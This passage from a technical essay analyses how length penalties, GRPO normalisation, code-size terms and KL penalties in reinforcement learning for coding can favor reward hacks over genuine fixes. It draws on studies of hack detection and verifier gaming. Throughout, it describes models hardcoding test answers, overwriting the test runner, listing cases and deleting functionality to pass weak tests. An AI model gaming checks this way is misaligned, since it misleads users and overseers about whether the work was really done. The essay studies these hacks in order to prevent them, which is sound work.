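hack: z = −870 ÷ 502 ≈ −1.73, σ(z) ≈ 0.15, R ≈ 1 − 0.4 × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, they are about +0.55 for each fix and +0.74 for the hack. Training reinforces both, but it reinforces the hack about a third more strongly. If eight rollouts all pass, six with fixes and two with hacks, each fix and each hack earns the same reward as before, but the advantages become −0.05 for fixes and +0.15 for hacks, so training makes the fixes less likely.

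Standardizing also discards how many tokens the hack saves. If the hack were only ten tokens shorter than the three fixes, z would still be −1.73 for the hack and +0.58 for each fix, with rewards of 0.94 and 0.74. Real fixes vary in length, which would hide a gap that small, but the penalty can still strongly favor a hack that saves very few tokens.

| Penalty | Invented setting | Fix, 1,620 tokens | Lookup hack, 460 tokens |
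|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cost | 0.0001 per token | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Soft limit | starts at 3,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Free allowance, then logarithmic | N = 1,000, α = 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Hard cap | 1,000 tokens | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine up to a budget | b = 2,000, λ = 0.2 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Standardized among correct rollouts | α = 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

### Why a hack needs less reasoning

All these results depend on the hack being shorter, which the running example assumes. The best evidence that it is shorter comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). They start from the idea that a model exploits a loophole when that is easier than solving the task, and they measure how much of its reasoning the model needs to get the reward. They cut the reasoning off at various points, force the model to answer at once, and record the expected reward at each cut. A model using a loophole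 can earn the reward almost immediately, while one that depends on its reasoning earns little until near the end. The score is the area under the curve of expected reward against cutoff point, and a high score means low effort.

The coding experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on 896 problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. In one setup, the prompt contained the correct solution and told the model not to use it. In the other, the reward was 1 if the program passed the tests or contained the keyword "else". Neither loophole produces a lookup hack, because a copied solution is a genuine fix obtained improperly, and a program that includes "else" to earn the reward is a test hack that doesn't get longer as the number of tests grows.

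In both setups, the models trained with a loophole reached high pass rates much earlier in their reasoning than models trained without one. Wang and colleagues then used the effort score to detect hacking and compared it with a larger language model that read the reasoning. They report F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the solution in its prompt, the effort score reached an F1 of about 0.6 on code, while the larger language model stayed below 0.1. In the equivalent mathematics setup, the figures were close to 1.0 and about 0.7. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, stopped writing any reasoning when "else" was enough to earn the reward.

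But hacking models did not reliably write shorter reasoning. In the mathematics runs, reasoning length changed in much the same way whether or not the model was hacking. In one example, the model works through a problem, reaches a wrong result and switches to the leaked answer at the end, so its reasoning now serves to justify an answer it already had.

This makes a length penalty more worrying in one respect, because the penalty could create the difference in length that it then rewards. Without a penalty, a hack may come with as much reasoning as a fix and pass the same tests. With one, the model can cut the unnecessary reasoning from a hack and still pass, but if it cuts too much from a fix, the fix starts to fail. This possibility follows from the effort measurements, but Wang and colleagues did not train with a length penalty, so they did not test it.

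Some hacks do take work. When Wang and colleagues replaced a leaked answer with a calculation of one to three steps, the model took longer to learn the hack, although every version ended near the maximum reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed a solution file within reach of agents playing the word game Wordle, at six levels of difficulty, from a file in plain view to an encrypted one in a maze of folders. The hack rate fell at each level, and two of the five models hacked every time at the easiest level and never at any other. An override hack that requires a search through a test system may therefore use more tokens than an easy fix. A hack that the model tries only after a long failed attempt at the task may also use more. In those cases a length penalty favors the fix.

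In other fields, reward hacks often make outputs longer, and developers add length penalties to stop them. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition model that listed more and more emotion words because each extra word raised its chance of a match. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers grew rapidly without a length penalty, while the reasoning before them barely changed. Language models that judge code can also favor longer outputs, but extra words don't raise the reward from a test suite.

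### GRPO's division by length

GRPO can favor short solutions even when the reward contains no length term. The original formula in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over the group, so

weight of each token = advantage of the rollout ÷ length of the rollout

In the typical group of 16, the pass/fail reward gives all four passing rollouts an advantage of +1.73. Dividing this by length gives each token of a 1,620-token fix a weight of about 0.0011. Each token of a 460-token hack gets about 0.0038, which is 3.5 times as much.

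The difference matters most where the model chooses an approach, which may be in an early sentence of its reasoning about returning the expected values directly. At that point, the one hack in the group contributes 0.0038 and the three fixes contribute 0.0032 combined, so the update slightly favors the hack even though fixes are more common.

Dividing by length has the opposite effect on failing rollouts: long failures are penalized less per token than short ones, so training discourages them less. Average response length can therefore grow during training even while the division favors the shorter of two passing solutions. Because the overall average can hide this bias, detecting it requires comparing lengths among passing rollouts.

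Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the rollout's own length. Every token in a passing rollout then has the same weight, so three fixes have three times the influence of one hack. An explicit length penalty still has an effect, because it acts through the advantage. Ordinary GRPO with such a penalty combines this effect with that of dividing by length. Adding the standardized penalty with α = 0.4 to the group above raises the hack's weight per token from 3.5 times that of a fix to about 4.8 times.

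Without a secondary term, the division has no effect in all-passing groups, so it matters most early in training, when groups are mixed.

### Side effects in a model trained on mathematics

In 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of the standardized penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on about 2,400 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per problem, and did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The largest cut left the model's output at about 15% of its original length. Accuracy on a recent set of competition problems held steady, though they tested only one attempt per problem at each stage.

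They then tested the model on tasks unlike those in training. One task was to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single misspelled word. Before training, the model checked the text word by word and answered correctly 94% of the time. After 100 steps with α = 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, it considered whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. It chose this approach at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed its plan as well as its wording. When the prompt asked for step-by-step work, the model went back to checking each word.

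The drop of roughly 2.3 standard errors, measured over about 100 attempts per model, is moderately strong evidence. The researchers compared the trained model with the original, not with a model trained without the penalty, so some of the drop may come from the training itself rather than the penalty.

In the other task, which involved code, the model received a class and had to turn one of its methods into a standalone function, redirect any calls to it, and return the complete program. The researchers used their most compressed model, trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and 60 more at α = 0.6, and ran 50 attempts per task. Accuracy fell sharply on two tasks. The model wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to the method before the one it had moved, but then often stopped, omitting the remaining methods, none of which needed any change. When the researchers reordered the class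 so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully.

They thought the model remained true to the essence of the task and skipped only the copying, and they found none of the side effects very concerning. That seems too generous for a coding agent, because the user had asked for the complete program, and a class with missing methods breaks any code that calls them. The checks caught the omission here, but tests that covered only the moved function would have passed, and the result would have been a test hack that was also shorter than the fix. A language model that read the reasoning could not detect the omission either, because the reasoning didn't mention it.

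The researchers also gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward one answer. More encouragingly, when the hint changed a model's choice, models trained with stronger length penalties were more likely to acknowledge in their reasoning that they had relied on it. This held even between responses of similar length, and the researchers had no good explanation. If the same happened in coding, hacks would be easier to spot by reading the reasoning, but the unmentioned omissions in the refactoring task are a reason to doubt that it would.

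The study's main limitation here is that the model trained on mathematics problems with known answers and had no coding tests to hack. The study therefore can't show whether a length penalty raises the share of solutions that hack the tests. It does show that a length penalty applied only to correct answers in one field can lead to lower-effort, less careful approaches in another.

### The missing coding experiment

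No published coding run appears to have varied a length penalty while hacks were available and measured how often the model hacked. The GDPO coding run had a gated length reward but did not measure hacking. The accounts of Composer 2 and FrogNano report how their penalties affected efficiency and length. *Countdown-Code* plots the hacking rate of a 7-billion-parameter model on two standard coding benchmarks against the size of a penalty in the reward, and the rate falls as the penalty grows. A similar plot for a length penalty would show whether it favors genuine fixes or hacks.

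The experiment would probably take little compute. In a public environment built from LeetCode problems, Qwen3-4B, the model from the mathematics study, learns within about 100 steps to overwrite the function that runs its tests. A developer could train it there with several values of α, including zero, and compare the share of responses that are hacks at similar pass rates. Recording the lengths of fixes and hacks within each group would show whether hacks were shorter from the start or became shorter under the penalty. Gwak and Ritter's shuffled scores could serve as a control.

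### Minimum lengths

A model can stop writing out its reasoning even without a length penalty. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to choose the better of two research ideas and was rewarded only for choosing correctly and using the required format. Late in training, its responses grew very long and its reward dropped. Its output then fell to nine tokens, just enough to state a choice in that format, and the reward recovered. Some developers therefore set a minimum length.

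The closest example to coding comes from Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn building regulations into code skeletons, which list the classes and functions a program needs without their contents. The main reward, at most 1, measured how closely the skeleton matched a reference. An output lost 3 points if it was shorter than 100 tokens and also more than 25 tokens away from the reference's length, so a short answer to a simple regulation wasn't penalized. Invalid Python lost 1 point. When they removed both penalties, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps into producing malformed definitions and single functions that did nothing. Because they removed both at once, the result doesn't show how much the length penalty contributed.

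Applied to the code in the running example, this rule would catch both the override hack, which has 25 tokens, and the lookup hack, which has 60, because the fix has 120. But with seven tests, the lookup hack would have 105 tokens and the rule would miss it.

The effect of a minimum length also depends on how it enters the reward. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* warns that subtracting a penalty for short outputs can give an empty page a higher reward than half a page. The OCRia-1 developers instead multiply the content scores by a factor that shrinks when the output is too short, so an empty output gains nothing.

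Padding is the larger problem. *Chart-RVR* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about charts and rewarded it for reaching a certain length of reasoning, which the model did by adding line breaks. The paper then switched to a partial reward at 100 tokens and a full one at a higher threshold, and gave nothing to responses with more than five line breaks in a row. *TRACE* (2026) rewarded the structure of arguments about school mathematics, but at first the reasoning shrank to a single claim. Adding a length term produced text that was well structured but factually irrelevant, and only an added reward for correct answers tied the reasoning to the facts.

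A reward that penalizes overlong responses can still lead to padding. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee rewarded a small model for summaries close to 20 characters long. The model ended up filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. Every response then had the same length, so the length reward could no longer correct the padding.

If a fix and a hack otherwise earn the same reward, a minimum length favors the fix only while the hack stays short. A model can lengthen a hack by adding reasoning that doesn't affect the answer, and the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments already wrote such reasoning without any reward for length. A developer could instead penalize low effort directly, measuring effort by how early the reasoning becomes sufficient to earn the reward. Wang and colleagues considered this penalty but did not try it. They expect that a model trained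 with it would learn to delay the hack until the end of its reasoning.

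## Preferences for smaller code and smaller patches

A size term penalizes the size of the model's submitted program, or of its changes to an existing program, but not the length of its reasoning. Developers add size terms because models often rewrite more code than a task needs, and someone has to review those changes. In the running example, code makes up only 120 of the fix's 1,620 tokens, so a size term can rank a fix and a hack quite differently from a penalty on the whole rollout.

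### When a lookup hack outgrows the fix

With n tests, the lookup hack has 15n tokens of code and the fix still has 120, and

15n < 120 exactly when n < 8

The lookup hack is therefore shorter than the fix with up to seven tests, the same size with eight, and longer with nine or more. The override hack, at 25 tokens, is always shorter than the fix.

Counting tokens across the whole rollout shifts the crossover considerably. The lookup hack also needs 400 tokens of reasoning, so its total for n tests is 400 + 15n tokens, which stays below 1,620 for up to 81 tests.

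| Tests | Lookup hack, code | Shorter code | Lookup hack, whole rollout | Shorter rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | hack | 460 | hack |
| 8 | 120 | tie | 520 | hack |
| 20 | 300 | fix | 700 | hack |
| 82 | 1,230 | fix | 1,630 | fix |

With 20 tests, the fix has 180 fewer tokens of code than the hack, but its rollout is 920 tokens longer. If a developer penalizes both lengths, the fix scores higher only when the penalty per code token is more than about five times the penalty per rollout token.

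Adding tests doesn't stop a code-size penalty from favoring the override hack. If all rollouts pass and are mixed as in the running example, the average program has 107 tokens with 4 tests and 145 with 20. A linear penalty on code length then gives the 120-token fix a negative advantage with 4 tests and a positive one with 20, but the override hack gets the largest advantage both times. Programs that read the answers from the test file, as some did in *EvilGenie*, don't grow as tests are added either. So a code-size term needs tests that the program can't read or change. If the term counts only changes to source files, an override hack that edits the test file incurs no penalty.

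Narrow patches are harder to deal with because they can be the genuine fix with pieces missing. The Roman numeral program without its entries for 500 and 400 is shorter than the full program, and adding tests doesn't remove its advantage unless one of them needs those entries. A size term penalizes every branch of a program, including branches that earn no pass/fail reward because the tests don't exercise them.

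### Why short programs tend to generalize

However, there is a reasonable argument for preferring smaller code. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved in *Occam's razor* that an efficient method for finding a nearly minimal hypothesis consistent with any set of examples is also an efficient learner, meaning that, given enough examples, its hypothesis will probably be close to right on new ones.

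A counting argument shows why. Call a program bad if it is wrong on at least 10% of inputs. A bad program passes one randomly drawn test with probability at most 0.9, and it passes m independent tests with probability at most 0.9 to the power m. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 100,000 to the power L programs of up to L tokens. Adding up their chances gives

chance that any bad program of up to L tokens passes ≤ 100,000^L × 0.9^m

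The bound covers all the bad programs at once, so it holds even if the model sees the tests before it writes anything. For the 120-token fix, the bound falls below 5% at about 13,000 tests. That number is very pessimistic, since most strings of tokens aren't sensible programs. But with four tests, even a single bad program chosen in advance could pass 66% of the time, so passing four tests is weak evidence for a program of any length.

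The bound depends on a program's length relative to the number of tests. A lookup hack has L = 15m, so each new test multiplies the number of possible programs by 100,000 to the power 15 but the chance of passing by only 0.9. The bound therefore never becomes useful, and passing more tests does not make the hack more credible. The crossover in the running example occurs for the same reason.

The argument does not apply to the override hack. The proof assumes that a bad program fails at least one test in ten on average, but an override hack passes every test, whatever its code does on real inputs.

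The other conditions are also hard to meet in coding RL. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* describes a setting with noiseless samples drawn independently from the same distribution. Developers tend to write tests around the reported bug rather than draw them at random, so a program can pass them all and still fail on most of what users do. The original results also depend strongly on perfect examples, as Sakakibara points out in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*. If a test expects a wrong answer, the genuine fix fails and only a program that special-cases the error can pass. The agents in *EvilGenie* hardcoded most often on the problems whose tests rejected valid answers.

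*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) objects to treating results of this kind as a proof of Occam's razor. The counting step works because there are few short programs, and an equally small set of long programs, fixed in advance, would get the same guarantee. The theorem therefore shows that passing many fair tests is better evidence for a program from a small set than for one from a large set, but it doesn't imply that the shorter of two passing programs is more likely to be right.

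### Listing answers instead of stating a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) reports lookup hacks in a setting where the hack can easily be longer than the real solution. Each task describes some trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a minimal rule, written as a small logic program, that explains the labels. A genuine solution might state that a train is eastbound if it has a red car, while a hack lists the eastbound trains by name.

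The ordinary check runs the program and compares its labels with the expected ones, so both answers pass. Helff and colleagues therefore ran each answer again after renaming all the trains and cars, and counted it as a shortcut if it passed only the first check. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names labels nothing correctly.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts and GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. The GPT-4 models and the Ministral models, which they classify as not trained with verifiable rewards, took none. For OpenAI's models, that classification is presumed. Two of the three open OLMo models that were trained with verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, had longer RL training than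 its predecessor and took 13.

A training experiment gives firmer evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary check and the other by the check with renamed objects. In the first run, the model's scores on the two checks diverged around step 250, and by the end the ordinary score was about 3.5 points higher on a scale of 10. The scores stayed together in the second run. Each condition had only one run, but the gap was large and appeared only where the reward allowed the hack.

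Helff and colleagues give no statistics on length, so only their examples show whether the shortcuts were longer than the rules. In one, GPT-5 mini listed ten trains as ten separate facts. Not counting spaces, that list takes 180 characters, while the red-car rule takes 44. In their two-train illustration, the list is shorter than the rule, at 36 characters compared with 44. Rules for the hardest tasks are longer than the red-car rule, so a list would need more trains to exceed their length, but a list always grows with the number of trains.

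The prompt asked for a minimal rule, but the models still listed trains. Neither check measured length, so a long list received the same reward as a short rule. In tasks like these, a penalty on answer length would often have favored the rule. A penalty on reasoning might have done so too, because the shortcuts were concentrated in rollouts with a lot of reasoning. Those were also the hard tasks, where the model may have tried to find a rule before giving up and listing trains.

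GPT-5 also wrote a disguised version that looks like a rule but is a long series of alternatives, each naming a particular car. It grows with the number of trains, as the plain list does, so a size term would penalize it even if a reader missed the trick.

### Evolved programs and automatic repair

Using size to break ties is an old idea. Genetic programming breeds programs by copying and altering those that score best, and the programs tend to grow over the generations. *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002) selected the smaller of two programs only when their scores, or the ranks of their scores, were equal. In two experiments, this reduced program size while scores stayed good, particularly when combined with a limit on depth. *Lexi2* (de Lima, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) combined the same tie-break with a newer selection method. Programs became smaller on all four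 problems tested, and scores improved on two and fell on none.

This is the strict priority described earlier, with size as the secondary term. The results are good evidence that breaking ties by size need not lower the main score. They provide little evidence about hacks, since the smaller program wins a tie whether or not it does the task.

Automatic program repair shows what can happen when the main score is a weak test suite. Earlier systems generated many candidate patches for a bug and accepted any that passed the project's tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reexamined the reported patches of three such systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Most of the patches did not produce correct outputs even on the tests, and had been accepted because of errors in the original evaluations.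 The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and were equivalent to a single change that deletes functionality.

Deleting faulty code often makes a failing test pass, and no other test fails if none covers what the code was meant to do. Qi and colleagues tested this approach with Kali, a repair system that only removes functionality. Kali produced at least as many test-passing patches, and at least as many correct ones, as three earlier systems.

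Size terms do not reliably discourage a model from deleting functionality. A penalty on total code size rewards deletion because it makes the program smaller. A penalty on patch size counts the deleted lines, but a model can disable a function of any length by inserting one early return statement. None of the three systems was a language model trained by RL, and today's models can write much better repairs. But the weakness was in the tests, and a size term gives a model an extra incentive to exploit weak tests by deleting code.

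### Rewards for small edits

Several 2026 projects train models to repair code with small edits because models rewrite too much. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example of a bug that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 instead deleted 5 lines and added 60, and both versions pass the same five tests.

Training on correctness alone can make this worse. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with plain GRPO to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. As the pass rate rose, the edits grew until the number of changed lines exceeded 60% of the original program's length. The paper then added a penalty on edit size. The penalty uses the same formula as the standardized length penalty in the previous section, with edit size in place of length, but applies only if enough of the group passes.

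The evaluation used new buggy programs with their own tests, which the reward did not use. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed and the percentage that both passed and had an edit no larger than the reference repair.

| Model and language | Passed, plain GRPO | Passed, with edit penalty | Small and passed, plain GRPO | Small and passed, with edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 80.5 | 79.1 | 34.3 | 68.0 |
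| 7B, Python | 89.8 | 91.2 | 47.4 | 81.6 |
| 3B, Verilog | 47.9 | 52.6 | 18.6 | 37.4 |
| 7B, Verilog | 68.4 | 68.7 | 8.5 | 68.1 |

The edits became much smaller, and the pass rate barely changed except in one case, where it rose by almost five points. For the 7-billion-parameter model on Python, the penalty had a weight of only 0.05 and applied only when at least 80% of the group passed. In such groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the effect of a small coefficient, which probably explains why such a low weight was enough. Raising the weight to 0.25 lowered the pass rate to 88.8%.

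Zhu and colleagues used a simpler reward. They injected bugs into working Python programs and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair them. A failing repair scored −0.2, and a passing one scored 0.1 minus its excess edit, meaning how much more of the program it changed than the reference repair did. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failure. On 400 programs with kinds of bugs that were not in the training data, the model passed 78.2% of the time with an average excess of 0.050, compared with 73.5% and 0.189 under a reward based on correctness alone. With 400 programs, the difference in pass rates could be chance, but the drop in excess is too large to be.

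The edits were also smaller on Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs. The 4-billion-parameter model changed 35 tokens per repair on average instead of 52. It solved few of these bugs before or after training, with pass rates of 7.4% and 7.0%.

These experiments are unusually well suited to rewarding small edits because both projects made their training bugs by damaging correct programs. Undoing the damage is usually both the genuine fix and close to the smallest edit that passes. Zhu and colleagues found that training with only a reward for small edits still led to a 77.5% pass rate, which they attribute largely to how they built the data. When a task asks for missing behavior, however, the genuine fix has to add code, while a special case for the tested input may take two lines. If such fixes and hacks all pass, Ke and colleagues' penalty favors the hacks, and giving the penalty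 a small weight does not prevent this under GRPO.

Even with injected bugs, the smallest passing edit can be a hack. Zhu and colleagues put up to ten bugs in each training program and kept the program if it failed the tests, so the tests had to detect only one of the bugs. If the tests detect seven of ten, a repair that corrects only those seven will pass, and it earns more than the genuine fix because the edit is smaller. Measuring the excess against the reference repair doesn't help, because that subtracts the same amount from every rollout on the task. Across their training methods, 8.5% of passing repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference. Some of these may be valid shorter fixes, but anyone looking for hacks should read them first. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with exactly one bug per program, which rules out these partial repairs, RL still reduced the excess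 from 0.089 in the untrained model to 0.024, and the pass rate stayed at about 75%.

Direct evidence also links large edits to risk. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 8,195 passing repairs by five frontier models. Among repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 36.4% changed the program's outputs, its side effects, or whether it modifies its inputs, compared with 1.6% of repairs no larger than the reference. Passing repairs that break behavior the tests don't cover count as test hacks, so a small-edit term should prevent some of them. The labels are uncertain because five models agreed only moderately on this category, and some of the changes may be harmless.

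A simpler remedy is to ask the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. This reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 model settings, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points.

*BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real GitHub issues, where the smallest passing patch is more likely to be a hack. It scores each sampled patch for applying cleanly and passing tests, subtracts a capped penalty for size, and trains a reward model to predict the result. The penalty has no gate, which is risky because a model can always make code smaller by writing almost none. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports RL policies that emit trivial code to satisfy an automated quality score.

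The reward model in *BoostAPR* reads only the patch, without the issue. This design resolved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 38.9% when the reward model was also given the issue and the code. But a special case and a general fix may both look reasonable without the issue for comparison, so the reward model has little besides size and style to tell them apart. Li and colleagues did not train a version without the size penalty, so its effect on pass rates and hacks is unknown.

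None of these three projects measured what share of solutions were hacks. A simple experiment based on the running example would be to train with a penalty on code size while showing the model 4, 8 or 20 read-only tests per task. If the crossover matters in practice, the penalty should make lookup hacks more common when there are few tests and less common when there are many.

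## KL penalties toward a reference model

Length and size penalties depend on the solution itself. A KL penalty depends on how probable the solution was before training, so it can favor a long fix over a short hack or the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model in training, π, from the reference model, π_ref, is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all outputs y of π(y) × ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

where each output is a complete rollout. To estimate it, draw a rollout from the trained model, divide its probability under that model by its probability under the reference model, take the natural logarithm, and average over many draws. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as training moves probability onto rollouts that the reference model rarely writes. The developer subtracts it from the expected reward:

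objective = expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL coefficient, β, sets the price of moving away.

In the running example, a trained model could reach a 100% pass rate with several kinds of solution. Suppose it writes only one kind, which the reference model writes with probability p, and rollouts within that kind keep their relative probabilities. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then −ln p.

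| A model that always passes and writes | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|
| Fixes and hacks in their original proportions | 1.39 |
| Only genuine fixes | 1.61 |
| Only lookup hacks | 3.22 |
| Only override hacks | 4.61 |

All four models earn the full pass/fail reward. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.18 larger for the model that writes only lookup hacks than for the one that keeps the original proportions. But the penalty is also smaller for keeping the original proportions than for writing only fixes, so it discourages removing the hacks as well as adding more.

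### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact optimum. Writing both parts as one sum gives

objective = sum of π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))]

where r(y) is the reward. Since r(y) equals β ln(exp(r(y)/β)), it can go inside the logarithm:

objective = −β × sum of π(y) × ln(π(y) ÷ [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide each by it to get a proper distribution:

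π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

objective = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on the trained model. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this identity to describe KL-penalized training as matching a target distribution instead of maximizing a reward.

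Dividing the formula for a hack by the formula for a fix removes Z:

odds of hack to fix = reference odds × exp((reward of hack − reward of fix) ÷ β)

If both earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds equal the reference odds for any β. The next table applies this to the running example with a pass/fail reward.

| β | Wrong answer | Genuine fix | Lookup hack | Override hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
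| Reference model | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely, but hacks remain 20% of passing solutions. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the filtered model, the distribution produced by sampling from the reference model and discarding every failure. This filtering leaves the relative probabilities of passing solutions unchanged.

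For this task, filtering raises the chance of a genuine fix from 0.20 to 0.80. But that depends on the reference model writing fixes more often than hacks. If 80% of the reference model's passing programs were hacks, 80% of the filtered model's programs would be too, even if every hack were longer than every fix.

The effect of a given β also depends on the reference model's pass rate. Dymetman calculates that for the optimal policy to pass 90% of the time, β must be 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. He suggests choosing a target pass rate and deriving β from it. If fixes and hacks earn exactly the same reward, the choice of target doesn't affect the hacked share.

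### How easily another term overturns the reference odds

A secondary term breaks that equality. In the running example, the reference model writes five fixes for each lookup hack, so the lookup hack becomes more common than the fix once its secondary score exceeds the fix's by more than β × ln 5. For the override hack, which the reference model writes once for every 20 fixes, the threshold is β × ln 20.

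The last column below shows the hacked share at the optimum under the earlier token penalty of 0.0001 per token. With that penalty, the lookup hack's reward is 0.116 higher than the fix's, and the override hack's is about 0.13 higher.

| β | Lookup hack overtakes the fix at | Override hack overtakes the fix at | Hacked share with the length price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 45% |
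| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.030 | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.001 and this per-token length penalty, a lookup hack needs to save only 17 tokens to overtake the fix. A KL penalty that small does not protect against a length term, and it also barely resists a term that favors fixes. If a judge scored every fix 0.01 higher than every hack, the optimal hacked share at β = 0.001 would fall from 20% to about 0.001%.

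GRPO lowers these thresholds further, because its division by the standard deviation magnifies differences in score but usually not the KL penalty.

### Resetting the reference model

As training moves the model away from its starting point, the KL penalty grows and can come to dominate the reward. Some developers therefore replace the reference model from time to time with the current model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out where this leads if each stage of training reaches its optimum. Each stage multiplies the probability of a solution by exp(r(y)/β), up to a common factor, so after k stages

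odds of hack to fix = original odds × exp(k × (reward of hack − reward of fix) ÷ β)

This is the optimum for a single stage with β divided by k. Two solutions with exactly equal rewards keep their original relative odds, but any difference in secondary reward counts k times. Suppose β = 0.1 and the lookup hack scores 0.02 higher than the fix, well below the threshold of 0.16. One stage multiplies the hack's odds relative to the fix by only 1.22, but nine stages multiply them by about 6, which makes the hack more common than the fix. Qu and colleagues prove that under repeated exact updates of this kind, the expected reward converges to its maximum, so with enough resets, only the solutions with the highest total reward remain.

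Resetting the reference model has the same optimum as using a smaller β, but training can take a different path. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a stronger one for evaluation. A 1-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summary 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets. No fixed value of β matched the result with resets, and lowering β in steps helped but still fell short. The largest gains came when the starting model was weak, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). Resets can therefore make a learned reward model safer to optimize. But if a length or judge term consistently favors hacks, each reset also makes the model's latest mix of fixes and hacks the new reference.

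### Collapse onto a few outputs

In practice, training may not come close to the filtered model, for two reasons that Dymetman gives. The network may be unable to represent the filtered model's distribution, which spreads probability over every passing solution in the right proportions. It is also much easier for the network to write one passing solution every time, because it only has to learn the next token at each step of a single text.

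A small β then makes matters worse. For two candidate models, the difference in the objective is

difference in pass rate − β × difference in KL

The smaller β is, the more the objective depends on pass rate. In the running example, a model that writes only lookup hacks has a KL 1.83 higher than the filtered model's. At β = 0.001 the extra penalty is only 0.0018, so the hacking model scores higher if its pass rate is 0.2 percentage points above that of the network's closest approximation to the filtered model. Any slightly more reliable approach can score higher in this way, and copying a few expected values may well be more reliable than working out an algorithm.

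Dymetman demonstrates the collapse in a miniature language with three symbols and sequences of length three. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 sequences pass. The trained model chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it can't directly match the last symbol to the first. At β = 0.2, the best model found by gradient ascent put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one. The filtered model gives about 49% to the other six passing sequences. The small model's limits don't fully explain the collapse, because another model of the same type came nearly twice as close to the filtered model by one standard measure.

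Collapse also occurred in a larger model that could represent the filtered model exactly. Early in training, the pressure to raise the pass rate drove the model to a single output before it could spread probability over others. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the problem, which suggests lowering β gradually. Dymetman calls the general claim a qualitative prediction and not a formal guarantee, and three-symbol sequences are much simpler than programs. He also notes that other work has found that RL-trained models lose diversity in practice.

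Once a model has collapsed, its KL cost depends on length. A model that always writes the same string y has

KL = −ln π_ref(y)

which is the sum of −ln(probability) over the string's tokens. Suppose the reference model's probabilities give an average of 0.3 per token. One particular fix with 1,620 tokens then costs 486, and one particular lookup hack with 460 tokens costs 138. At β = 0.001, the charges are 0.49 and 0.14, so the penalty favors the hack by 0.35.

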